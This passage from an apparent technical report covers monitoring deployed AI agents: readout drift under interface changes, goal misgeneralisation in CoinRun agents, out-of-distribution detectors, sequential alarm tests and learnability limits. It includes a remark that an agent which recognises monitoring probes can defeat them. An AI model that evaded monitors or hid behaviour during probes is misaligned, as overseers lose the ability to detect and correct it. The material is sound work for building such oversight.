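$$\hat F_2 - F_2^* = (F_1^* - F_2^*) + (\hat F_1 - F_1^*) + (\hat F_2 - \hat F_1)$$

The first part is the target shift, the change in what the agent ought to do. The second is the training residual, the error left after training. The third is the readout drift, the change in what the agent actually does.

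For example, suppose a purchasing agent can order now or wait. In the training interface, the best score for ordering is 2 points higher than the best score for waiting, and the agent scores ordering 1.5 points higher. In the new interface, cancelling an order costs money, so waiting is now better by 1 point. The agent still favours ordering by 0.5. The target shift is 2 − (−1) = 3, the training residual is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the readout drift is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. They add up to an error of 1.5. The drift reduced the error because the agent moved part of the way towards waiting.

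Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on three families of small web tasks from the MiniWoB++ collection. The model saw each situation as a list of labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions, and answered with a short code for an action. To isolate the drift, the researchers then changed only the format. They kept the rewards, the effects of every action and the reference probabilities fixed, so the best decision in every situation stayed the same.

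| Presentation | Situations in which the most likely action changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Actions shown as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% |

A utility function over the results of each action would have made identical predictions for all six presentations, but the agent's choices changed, and it failed most tasks after the fields were reversed. The damage depends on which choices change as well as how many. Shifting the codes changed fewer choices than reversing them but caused more tasks to fail, because a mistake matters more in a situation that the agent often reaches or can't recover from.

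The tasks are very small, and the model is small and trained with one format at a time. The researchers needed that simplicity to calculate the best decision in every situation. A larger model trained on many formats may well be less sensitive, but the experiment doesn't show how much less. In a more realistic test, the researchers ran an unchanged Qwen3.5-9B through five coding-agent interfaces, and its accuracy on a set of command-line tasks ranged from 47.9 to 64.1 percent. Those interfaces differ in tools and control logic as well as format, so readout drift can't account for the whole range.

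### When the goal was ambiguous in training

The target shift corresponds to an older worry called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known example, published in 2021 and 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

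During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same actions. An observer who fitted a utility function to the agents' behaviour there could have chosen either goal, and could only have found out which was right by testing the agents on levels where the two goals conflict.

The CoinRun agents didn't adjust when the best action changed, while the agent in the experiment with reversed fields moved away from the best action even though it had stayed the same. Probes that separate rival goals would reveal the first kind of failure but could miss the second if they all use one format.

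### Retraining for the new interface

Further training can repair a bad transfer. Mu and colleagues moved their trained web agent to an interface that let it make two clicks in one decision. This slightly raised the best achievable result, but the agent did worse than before. They then trained one copy further in the new interface and another for just as long in the old one. The copy trained in the new interface did better than both the original agent and the other copy.

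They explain such reversals by splitting an agent's average return in an interface into two terms. The ceiling is the best return that any agent could get there, and the mismatch is what this agent loses through its own decisions:

$$\text{return} = \text{ceiling} - \text{mismatch}$$

In the experiment with reversed fields, the ceiling stayed at 0.438 while the mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046. The return can be negative because it includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training in a fixed interface changes only the mismatch, so a new interface can look bad at first because the agent hasn't learned to use it.

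Mu and colleagues tested nine changes of interface that initially made an agent perform worse but could still have led to better performance later. After further training, all seven changes that raised the best achievable performance produced better results than the original agent and interface, while the two that lowered it produced no gain. The size of the initial loss predicted the final result poorly.

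Retraining can adapt an agent to a new interface, but the developer can no longer rely on the old utility function or test results, even in the old interface. In the two-click experiment, the agent's return in the old interface fell as it adapted to the new one, so a company that keeps both interfaces in service would need to test the retrained agent in each.

### Checking a format before using it

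A developer can check for readout drift by presenting the same order in several formats that shouldn't affect the choice. This doesn't require a utility function or solving for the best decision. For the office-equipment agent, the developer might swap the price and delivery columns, replace the table with a list or relabel the offers. If the agent chooses a different offer, at least one format has influenced its choice. The developer can ignore switches within the declared margin.

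This check can reveal a fragile agent with little effort, but passing it gives only limited assurance about untested formats. The web agent performed well with a list of actions and failed badly with reversed fields, and it isn't obvious from the changes themselves which one would cause the failure. If the developer tests three convenient formats and the company later adopts a fourth for other reasons, the fourth isn't interchangeable with the first three, so their results can't support a forecast interval for it.

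## How can a monitor tell that the agent has left its domain?

Tests before deployment cover the agent and the orders at that time, but customers may later place different orders, or a provider may update the language model without notice. A monitor is a procedure that runs during deployment and raises an alarm when the agent appears to have left its declared domain. It can check the declared conditions, score how unusual the agent's inputs or internal activations are, or track the agent's choices. Only the last method measures whether the expected-utility model still predicts those choices, but it is the slowest because it has to wait for the agent to make mistakes.

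### Checking the declared conditions

The simplest monitor is a program that checks each order against the declaration, as with the office-equipment agent. Changes to the interface are harder to catch because they don't appear in the order. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging an approval for every change to the system prompt or to the settings that turn the model's probabilities into text, and tracking which version of a vendor's model is running. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can also start in the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy.

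Reasoning settings also belong on the list. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers deliberately changed models' behaviour and tried to measure the change, but a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of it. A model could therefore pass a test with reasoning switched on and fail the same test after a company switched reasoning off to save money.

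A monitor of this kind misses any condition that nobody listed and any change that leaves the label the same. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update by the provider, the assistant occasionally ignores the instruction. No error appears, and the company notices the pattern only after weeks of falling satisfaction scores.

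### Distance and disagreement

Since nobody can list every condition that matters, many monitors instead measure how far an input is from a set of reference inputs. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the reference data. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is a list of the input's features, *μ* is the average of those features in the reference data, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together.

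Suppose budget and quantity have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference orders. An order that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An order with a budget two standard deviations above average and a quantity two standard deviations below has a distance of about 8.9, because large budgets for few items are rare.

The features can also be activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for software built on language models, averages a new prompt's activations in the second-to-last layer. It measures the distance from this average to the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

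An ensemble provides another kind of score. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and checks whether they agree. Their answers to familiar inputs tend to be similar, but nothing in the training forces them to agree elsewhere. The usual measure is

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where *p*ₘ is the prediction of network *m*, *p̄* is the average prediction of all *M* networks, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If two networks both give supplier X a 50 percent chance, the average prediction and the individual ones all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one network is certain of X and the other is certain of Y, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the individual predictions have none, so the disagreement is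 1 bit. The developer of a purchasing agent could train five small networks to predict the agent's choices and compare them on each new order, which would cost much less than training five agents.

### What such scores have detected in agents

Most of these methods come from image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) argues that benchmarks with separate images are a poor guide for reinforcement learning, where observations arrive in sequence and depend on the agent's earlier actions.

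*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average of the observations over an episode and the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data. This simple detector matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests. It was about five percentage points more accurate than strong baselines and needed about 600 times less computation.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed a score that compares how likely each step of a run is forwards and in reverse. A version that used only the forward likelihood had significantly better precision and recall overall and detected changes sooner.

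*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined a language-model customer-service agent on tau-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks. The detector recorded the agent's activations at every turn, measured their distance from those in successful runs, and scored each run by its most distant step. This distance was a usable signal of silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal without producing an error. It is harder to tell how well such a detector finds the step that caused the failure, because the steps that researchers had labelled as failures were mostly near the end of the run. A rule that simply guesses a late step can therefore score well, so any detector has to be compared with such a rule.

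These studies concern changed environments and failed tasks, but none tested whether a high score predicts that an agent will depart from a fitted utility function.

### Unusual inputs and failed predictions

An input monitor can miss a complete change in how the agent chooses. Suppose the purchasing agent's provider updates the model, and the agent now always takes the cheapest offer, whatever its risk of late delivery. It commits a violation whenever a high risk of late delivery makes the cheapest offer clearly worse than another. But customers are still placing the same kinds of order, so any score computed only from the orders has the same distribution as before, whatever features it uses. A monitor of activations might react, since an update changes the network, but it might react just as strongly to an update that left every choice the same.

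A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm when the utility model still holds. For example, a company that has ordered two or three chairs at a time for months might order 40 standing desks for a new office. The order is far from the reference data, but it meets every declared condition and the agent still picks the offer with the lowest expected cost.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores are unreliable even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The distance measures how unusual the network's features are, not whether the input comes from a new source. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. In a random pair of one dog and one familiar picture, the dog had the higher score only 53.7 percent of the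 time. This was barely better than chance, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats.

Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images too, for instance when an image shows several objects and more than one label is correct.

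Li and colleagues argue that ensembles have a related defect. Disagreement between the networks reflects uncertainty about which one is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with a similar method, detection got worse as they added familiar training data. Their criticism is about classifiers, and the developer of a narrow agent may be able to choose features that matter for the task. Even then, the score can only help the developer choose which orders to examine.

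### Watching the choices

The developer can monitor the agent's choices by mixing probes in with the real orders and counting how often the agent violates the declared model. This would expose the agent that had started to ignore late delivery, provided that the cheapest offer in some probes is clearly not the best.

When the declaration includes both the utility function and the probabilities, a program can score real orders as well. This requires nothing extra, but a change in the violation rate is then harder to interpret, because it may reflect more difficult orders rather than a change in the agent. Probes from a fixed distribution distinguish these explanations. In many real orders, all the offers will also fall within the declared margin, so no choice could count as a violation.

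A cheaper check is to give the same probes to the old and new versions of an agent after every update. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_x\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or passing the request to a person. A change isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may be better. The statistic also misses changes within one type of outcome. If "placed an order" is the outcome, the statistic is zero even when the agent switches supplier every time, so the developer of a purchasing agent should record which offer it took.

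The placement of probes also matters because probes in fresh conversations would not detect drift that builds up within a session. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures changes of persona by placing probes at several points in long coding sessions.

A monitor that checks the agent's choices can still miss failures that occur between probes or on rare kinds of order, and an agent that recognises the probes can defeat it. The monitor also needs a rule for how many violations are too many.

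### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. If a developer runs a fresh test every week, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent after 20 weeks and 93 percent after a year.

Repeatedly checking one growing sample causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 observations and repeatedly recalculated a standard lower confidence bound for their average. The bound was wrong about 10 percent of the time at any single check, as intended, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10 percent as the checks continued.

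*Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways of detecting changes in systems where one language model judges another's output. A rolling version of a standard test raised false alarms on 75 percent of the drift-free streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another. A sequential test, which can be checked after every observation, raised them on 3 percent. It detected 97 percent of the drifts in the first dataset and 83 to 100 percent in the second, depending on the kind of drift.

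### An alarm for the 5 percent limit

A monitor can use a sequential test to check a declared violation rate of at most 5 percent. It starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4 after each violation and by 0.842 after each pass, and raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

For instance, three violations in the first nine probes raise the alarm, because the score is then 4³ × 0.842⁶, or about 22.8. If the third violation comes on the tenth probe, the score is only about 19.2 and the monitor continues.

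The two factors compare a violation rate of 20 percent with one of 5 percent. A violation is 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as likely at the higher rate, and a pass is 0.80/0.95 = 0.842 times as likely. If the true rate is *v*, the average factor is

$$4v + 0.842(1-v)$$

which is 0.9999 at a rate of 5 percent and less at lower rates. As long as the agent keeps to the limit, the score is therefore never expected to grow from one probe to the next.

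In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality for such scores. If *S*ₙ is never negative, starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, then for any threshold *c* above 1,

$$\Pr(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

With a threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays games that are at best fair. Whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop, the expected final sum is at most one dollar. If the rule is to stop on reaching 20 dollars, the expected final sum is at least 20 dollars times the probability of getting there, so that probability can't exceed one in 20.

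The guarantee requires the chance of a violation to be at most 5 percent at every probe, whatever happened in earlier probes. An agent with memory could break this requirement by repeating an early mistake, even if its long-run average stayed below 5 percent. The office-equipment declaration sets separate limits for small and large budgets, so its monitor needs two scores. Raising both thresholds to 40 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

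### How long the alarm takes

If the true violation rate has risen to 20 percent, the natural logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842, or about 0.14, per probe. It must reach ln 20, or about 3, to trigger the alarm, which gives an estimate of 21 probes. The actual average is about 26, because the score rises in jumps and usually overshoots 20. If the company inserts one probe for every ten orders, the agent will handle about 260 orders before the alarm.

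This bet can miss smaller increases. At a violation rate of 10 percent, twice the limit, the logarithm of the score falls on average, so the alarm may never sound. Multiplying the score by 2 after a violation and by 0.947 after a pass would detect a 10 percent rate in about 160 probes and a 20 percent rate in about 34. A developer who doesn't know how large the increase will be can run both scores and raise the alarm when their average reaches 20. The same guarantee applies because the average starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while the violation rate is within the limit.

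In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) had two versions of a language model answer the same prompts. A program scored the answers for toxicity, and a small neural network learned how to bet on the difference between the scores. The test can tolerate small changes, but the researchers used a strict version without that tolerance when they gradually removed the safety training from three models. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80 percent of the time, and larger changes needed fewer prompts. It raised false alarms less than 5 percent of the time.

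### When the change begins late

The score shrinks while the agent behaves well, so it has further to climb before it triggers the alarm after a later change. After 100 probes with exactly five violations, the score is about 0.00008. If the violation rate then jumps to 20 percent, the alarm takes more than 90 further probes on average, compared with 26 if the score had not shrunk.

The usual remedy is CUSUM, which resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead adds 1 to the score before each multiplication. Both effectively keep restarting the test, so a long period of good behaviour no longer delays detection much.

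Restarting weakens the guarantee because a false alarm will now happen eventually. The threshold sets only a minimum for the average number of probes until the first false alarm, so a threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 probes. With a threshold of 1,000, the average is at least 1,000 probes, and CUSUM detects a rise to 20 percent in fewer than 55 probes on average, whenever the rise begins.

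### Conformal test martingales

The worked alarm needs a declared limit on the violation rate. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk (2019) reviews in *Testing randomness*, can instead test whether anything has changed since the reference period. A martingale is a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. These tests assume that the data are exchangeable before the change, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely.

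For the purchasing agent, the method would work like this:

1. Score how odd each choice is, for example by how much its expected cost exceeds the lowest available.
2. Calculate the share of all scores so far that are at least as odd as the newest, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, this share, called a *p*-value, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet against that. One bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*, so it grows when *p* is small. Another bets on large values, and the method shifts money between them.
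4. Raise the alarm when the money has grown a hundredfold. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tested the method on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, then gave the monitor 1,000 more white wines followed by red ones. When the score was based on the prediction error, the median delay before the alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network and 156 for a support vector model. When the score used only the size of the error, the delay for the support vector model rose to 720. The shortest delay, 29 red wines, came from scoring each wine by its distance to the nearest training example. That score doesn't use wine quality, so it could have raised the alarm even if the predictions had stayed accurate.

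Late changes are again hard to detect, because the gambler's money shrinks before the change and must recover before the alarm sounds. In simulations without any change, the money typically fell to about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million observations. Vovk and colleagues therefore combine the basic alarm with CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts. They also found that the money can stop growing some time after a change, because the new data gradually become part of the reference.

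*Testing exchangeability* (2021) restricts the guarantee to decisions to stop the test that are based on the *p*-values, not on the raw data. An operator who reads the orders and stops the test when something looks odd therefore loses the guarantee.

### Tracking the violation rate

A conformal martingale detects change, whether harmful or harmless, so it can't detect an agent that has violated its declaration at a steady rate since the first day. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with a classifier. When all the data came from a harmful new distribution, the martingales didn't grow. When 100 observations from the old distribution came first, many of the martingales still missed the change, although accuracy had fallen by more than ten percentage points. The martingales also behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless.

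Their alternative is to track the risk, which is the average of a chosen loss. Before deployment, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound *U* on the risk. During deployment, the monitor keeps updating a lower bound *L*ₜ that remains valid under continual looks. With a tolerance *τ*, it raises the alarm when

$$L_t > U + \tau$$

The method assumes that the loss is bounded and the observations are independent, and it needs the correct answers, though they may arrive late. It allows the distribution to keep drifting. In an experiment with handwritten digits and a tolerance of ten percentage points, several distortions were tested, but only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the alarm. With photographs and a tolerance of five points, only the thickest artificial fog consistently raised it.

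Correct answers are often hard to obtain, but for the purchasing agent the monitor can get them immediately from the declared utility function. The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the monitor can compare *L*ₜ directly with the declared 5 percent.

The running average can be slow to show a late change. If the agent has violated the model in 20 of its first 1,000 orders and the rate then jumps to 20 percent, the average reaches 5 percent only after about 200 more orders, and the lower bound takes even longer. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but again causes occasional false alarms.

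### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies conformal martingales so that they ignore mild changes in the inputs. It uses two monitors, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that monitor detects a change, the main monitor starts reweighting its reference data to resemble the new inputs, then tests whether the relation between inputs and outcomes is still the same. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation has probably changed. If both do, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to work.

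This requires accurate weights, which the system estimates as data arrive. Each observation may also depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition, and Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds in their experimental setting.

In a test on medical spending, they changed the mix of patients in a way that did no harm to the predictions. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one didn't. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes instead, the input monitor stayed low while the main monitor raised the alarm, much as in the example of the updated purchasing agent. They also compared the average number of observations needed to detect such harmful changes:

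| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast without restarts, but restarts mostly closed the gap. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weights helped by reducing unnecessary alarms. Martingales look much better in these results than in those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, probably in part because WATCH started with a large reference sample, whereas the earlier tests had at most 100 observations from before the change.

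A monitor that ignores changes in the inputs can miss a violation rate that has risen above its declared limit. If an agent violates the model more often on large orders, its overall rate can exceed the declared 5 percent when large orders become more common. The agent still treats each kind of order as it did before, so WATCH should adapt and raise no alarm. Tracking the violation rate on real orders would eventually reveal the excess, but probes in the original mix of order sizes would not.

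## What can be guaranteed about verification and detection?

A monitor trained only on familiar orders cannot learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar order. It is also impossible to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it using only a record of its choices. Theorists have still proved useful guarantees for predictors that may abstain on single inputs or reject a whole batch. These guarantees hold under almost any change in the inputs, but they need other assumptions that language-model agents often break, such as that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

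### When unfamiliar inputs can't be detected

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied learners that train only on familiar inputs. In deployment, a share *α* of the inputs comes from a new source, and the learner knows neither *α* nor the source. They call detection learnable for a collection of sources if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on all of them as its training sample grows.

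Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make this impossible. Suppose that 20 percent of a purchasing agent's familiar orders are rush orders, and that a new source sends only rush orders. If 10 percent of deployed orders come from the new source, a detector that accepts everything misclassifies 10 percent of orders, while one that flags every rush order misclassifies 18 percent. If half of deployed orders come from the new source, the error rates are 50 and 10 percent. The better detector depends on *α*, the share of orders from the new source, which can't be estimated from the familiar orders.

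Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that must hold for every *α* if detection is to be learnable:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here *R*^in is a detector's error on familiar inputs, *R*^out is its error on unfamiliar ones, and *R*^α is the weighted average. In the example, accepting everything makes *R*^in zero and flagging everything makes *R*^out zero, so the right-hand side is always zero. The left-hand side is 10 percent at both values of *α*. If the sources can be anything, they can overlap, so no useful family of detectors works for all sources.

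Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection across all such sources is learnable for detectors built from standard neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain impossible even with no restriction on the detector and no limit set in advance on the sample size. For example, if familiar parcels weigh 200 and 201 grams, a learner can't tell whether a 200.5-gram parcel is familiar, because unfamiliar weights may lie anywhere in between.

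Detection becomes learnable when a known gap separates the two kinds of input. If every unfamiliar parcel differs by more than 10 grams from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within 10 grams of a parcel in its sample. It will never accept an unfamiliar parcel, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. If the familiar weights also lie within a known range, the learner can calculate in advance how large a sample it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for two non-overlapping distributions when one of them is sufficiently smooth.

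Fang and colleagues show that if the number of possible familiar sources is finite, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single detector is nearly the best on inputs from that source and from every possible new source at once. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they find similar limits for methods that only rank inputs by how familiar they look. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

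Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as these gaps. But a developer can't confirm a gap from familiar data alone, and some of the most important differences are small. An offer for a single purchase and one for a subscription may be identical except for the words "renews monthly". A program that checks offers against the declared exclusion of subscriptions doesn't have to learn this difference if the offer states it in a standard field.

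### What choices can't reveal

A developer who wants to know an agent's actual utility function faces another limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. Suppose an agent always takes the cheapest offer. Both of these descriptions fit:

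- The agent likes low prices and always takes the offer it likes most.
- The agent likes high prices and always takes the offer it likes least.

Further observations can't show which of the two descriptions is right, because both predict the same choice from every menu. If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits any given behaviour, because one planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

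Preferring the simpler description doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little to the program, so the reversed description is about as simple as the original. Some useless descriptions are close to the simplest possible, such as one that combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward. They argue that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases would be longer, though they present this as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any favoured description short.

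Predicting an agent's choices requires much less than recovering its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and so can predict every choice, yet the observer still can't recover the reward function. An expected-utility model avoids this problem by fixing the planner in advance. It treats the agent as a maximiser and fits utilities that its choices would maximise. For an agent that always takes the cheapest offer, the fitted function will assign higher utility to lower prices, and its predictions will be correct even if the agent prefers high prices and chooses badly.

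The difference matters if something changes the agent's competence, or if another system acts on the fitted utilities as though they were the agent's real wishes. For example, if an update fixed the planner in the second description, the agent would start buying the most expensive offers. To rule out such descriptions, an observer needs assumptions about how people or agents make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions because they can't be inferred from choices alone.

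### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a positive result for deployment inputs of any kind by letting the learner see a sample of them and abstain on some. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution *P* and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution *Q*. It produces a predictor *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which it is willing to predict. If *f*(*x*) is the correct label, the two errors are

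$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x) \text{ and } x\in S]$$

The learner must keep their sum below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, whatever *P* and *Q* are. The definition limits rejections on *P* rather than on *Q* because no learner can guarantee few rejections on *Q*. If every input in deployment is unlike the training data, rejecting nearly all of them may be the right response.

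Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of predictors for a rival that agrees with *h* on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployed ones.
3. Reject every input on which *h* and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

For example, suppose an agent pays for express delivery only when the budget falls within one unbroken range. Tests show that it pays at 300 and 700 dollars but not at 200 or 800. The lower end of the range could be anywhere between 200 and 300 dollars, so the learner should abstain on budgets in that gap if many orders in deployment have them. If few do, it can guess, because mistakes will be rare.

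The learner needs the unlabelled inputs because, without them, someone who found a single mistake could send that input repeatedly and the learner would have no basis for rejecting it. In a stronger version of the result, the learner still makes few mistakes on the batch even when an adversary who knows the training data, the correct labels and *h* chooses the deployed inputs one by one.

This protection requires a lot of data. With *n* labelled examples and *n* unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that err_*Q* is at most 2*ε*\* and rej_*P* at most *ε*\*, where

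$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible the family of predictors is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, and it equals 10 for linear rules over nine features. For those rules, limiting mistakes to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about two million labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs. Fifty-nine probes without a mistake support the same limit for a fixed model, but only if deployed orders follow the declared distribution. Better algorithms would still need most of the data, because for some families the combined error can't shrink faster than in proportion to √(*d*/*n*).

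### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the predictor with the fewest errors in a family, which can take impractically long even for simple families. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods by letting the learner reject the deployment data as a whole. With high probability, the learner must meet two requirements:

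- Soundness: if it accepts, its predictor has an error of at most *ε* on the deployment distribution.
- Completeness: if the deployed inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

They make no assumptions about the deployment distribution, but they do restrict the training distribution and the family of rules that may produce the labels. For inputs with *m* features, the main results are:

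| Rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the origin | Log-concave (a class that includes the bell curve), standardised | Polynomial in *m* and 1/*ε* |
| Linear rules that fit perfectly | Gaussian | *m*^O(log 1/*ε*) |
| Linear rules that fit imperfectly | Gaussian, or uniform over yes-or-no features | *m*^Õ(1/*ε*²) |
| Combinations of *ℓ* linear rules that must all hold | Gaussian, or uniform over yes-or-no features | *m*^Õ(*ℓ*⁶/*ε*²) |
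| Decision trees of size *s* | Uniform over yes-or-no features | *m*^O(log(*s*/*ε*)) |

The O notation omits constants and, where the O has a tilde, smaller factors. If we ignore these, with ten features and a tolerance of 5 percent, the upper limit is thousands of steps for linear rules that fit perfectly and 10⁴⁰⁰ steps for those that don't. A real program might need fewer steps, but a limit of 10⁴⁰⁰ gives no practical assurance.

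Several of the methods compare moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. The learner rejects if the moments of the deployed inputs differ noticeably from those of the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled examples. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the deployed ones if the moments match.

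This can't be done efficiently for some families that are learnable without distribution shift. One is the family of monotone rules, where raising a feature never changes the answer from yes to no. Known methods learn such rules in time roughly exponential in √*m*, but any method that meets both requirements needs time exponential in *m*.

Rejection doesn't imply that the predictor would fail. The completeness guarantee applies only when the distributions are identical, so a test may reject harmless changes and still meet the definition.

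### Later results and the value of asking questions

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to cover models that predict numbers as well as categories, including some neural networks. When the training inputs are bounded, the extended method's running times match the best known ones for learning without distribution shift.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a batch has found some difference between training and deployment. Their method repeats this step on smaller regions to identify which inputs to reject. An efficient batch test for linear rules over arbitrary training data would therefore solve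 a learning problem that researchers have long tried and failed to solve efficiently.

The same paper also gives an efficient method for linear rules that avoids this obstacle. It makes no assumptions about either distribution, but the learner must be able to choose inputs and ask for their labels before deployment. A developer who probes an agent does much the same thing, so a developer who can construct orders and observe the agent's choices may achieve more than one who has only a log of past orders.

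*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns rules that fit imperfectly. For such rules, the usual definition of testable learning allows a larger error, so known hardness results for ordinary learning don't directly apply. The paper proposes a stricter error standard to which those results do apply.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

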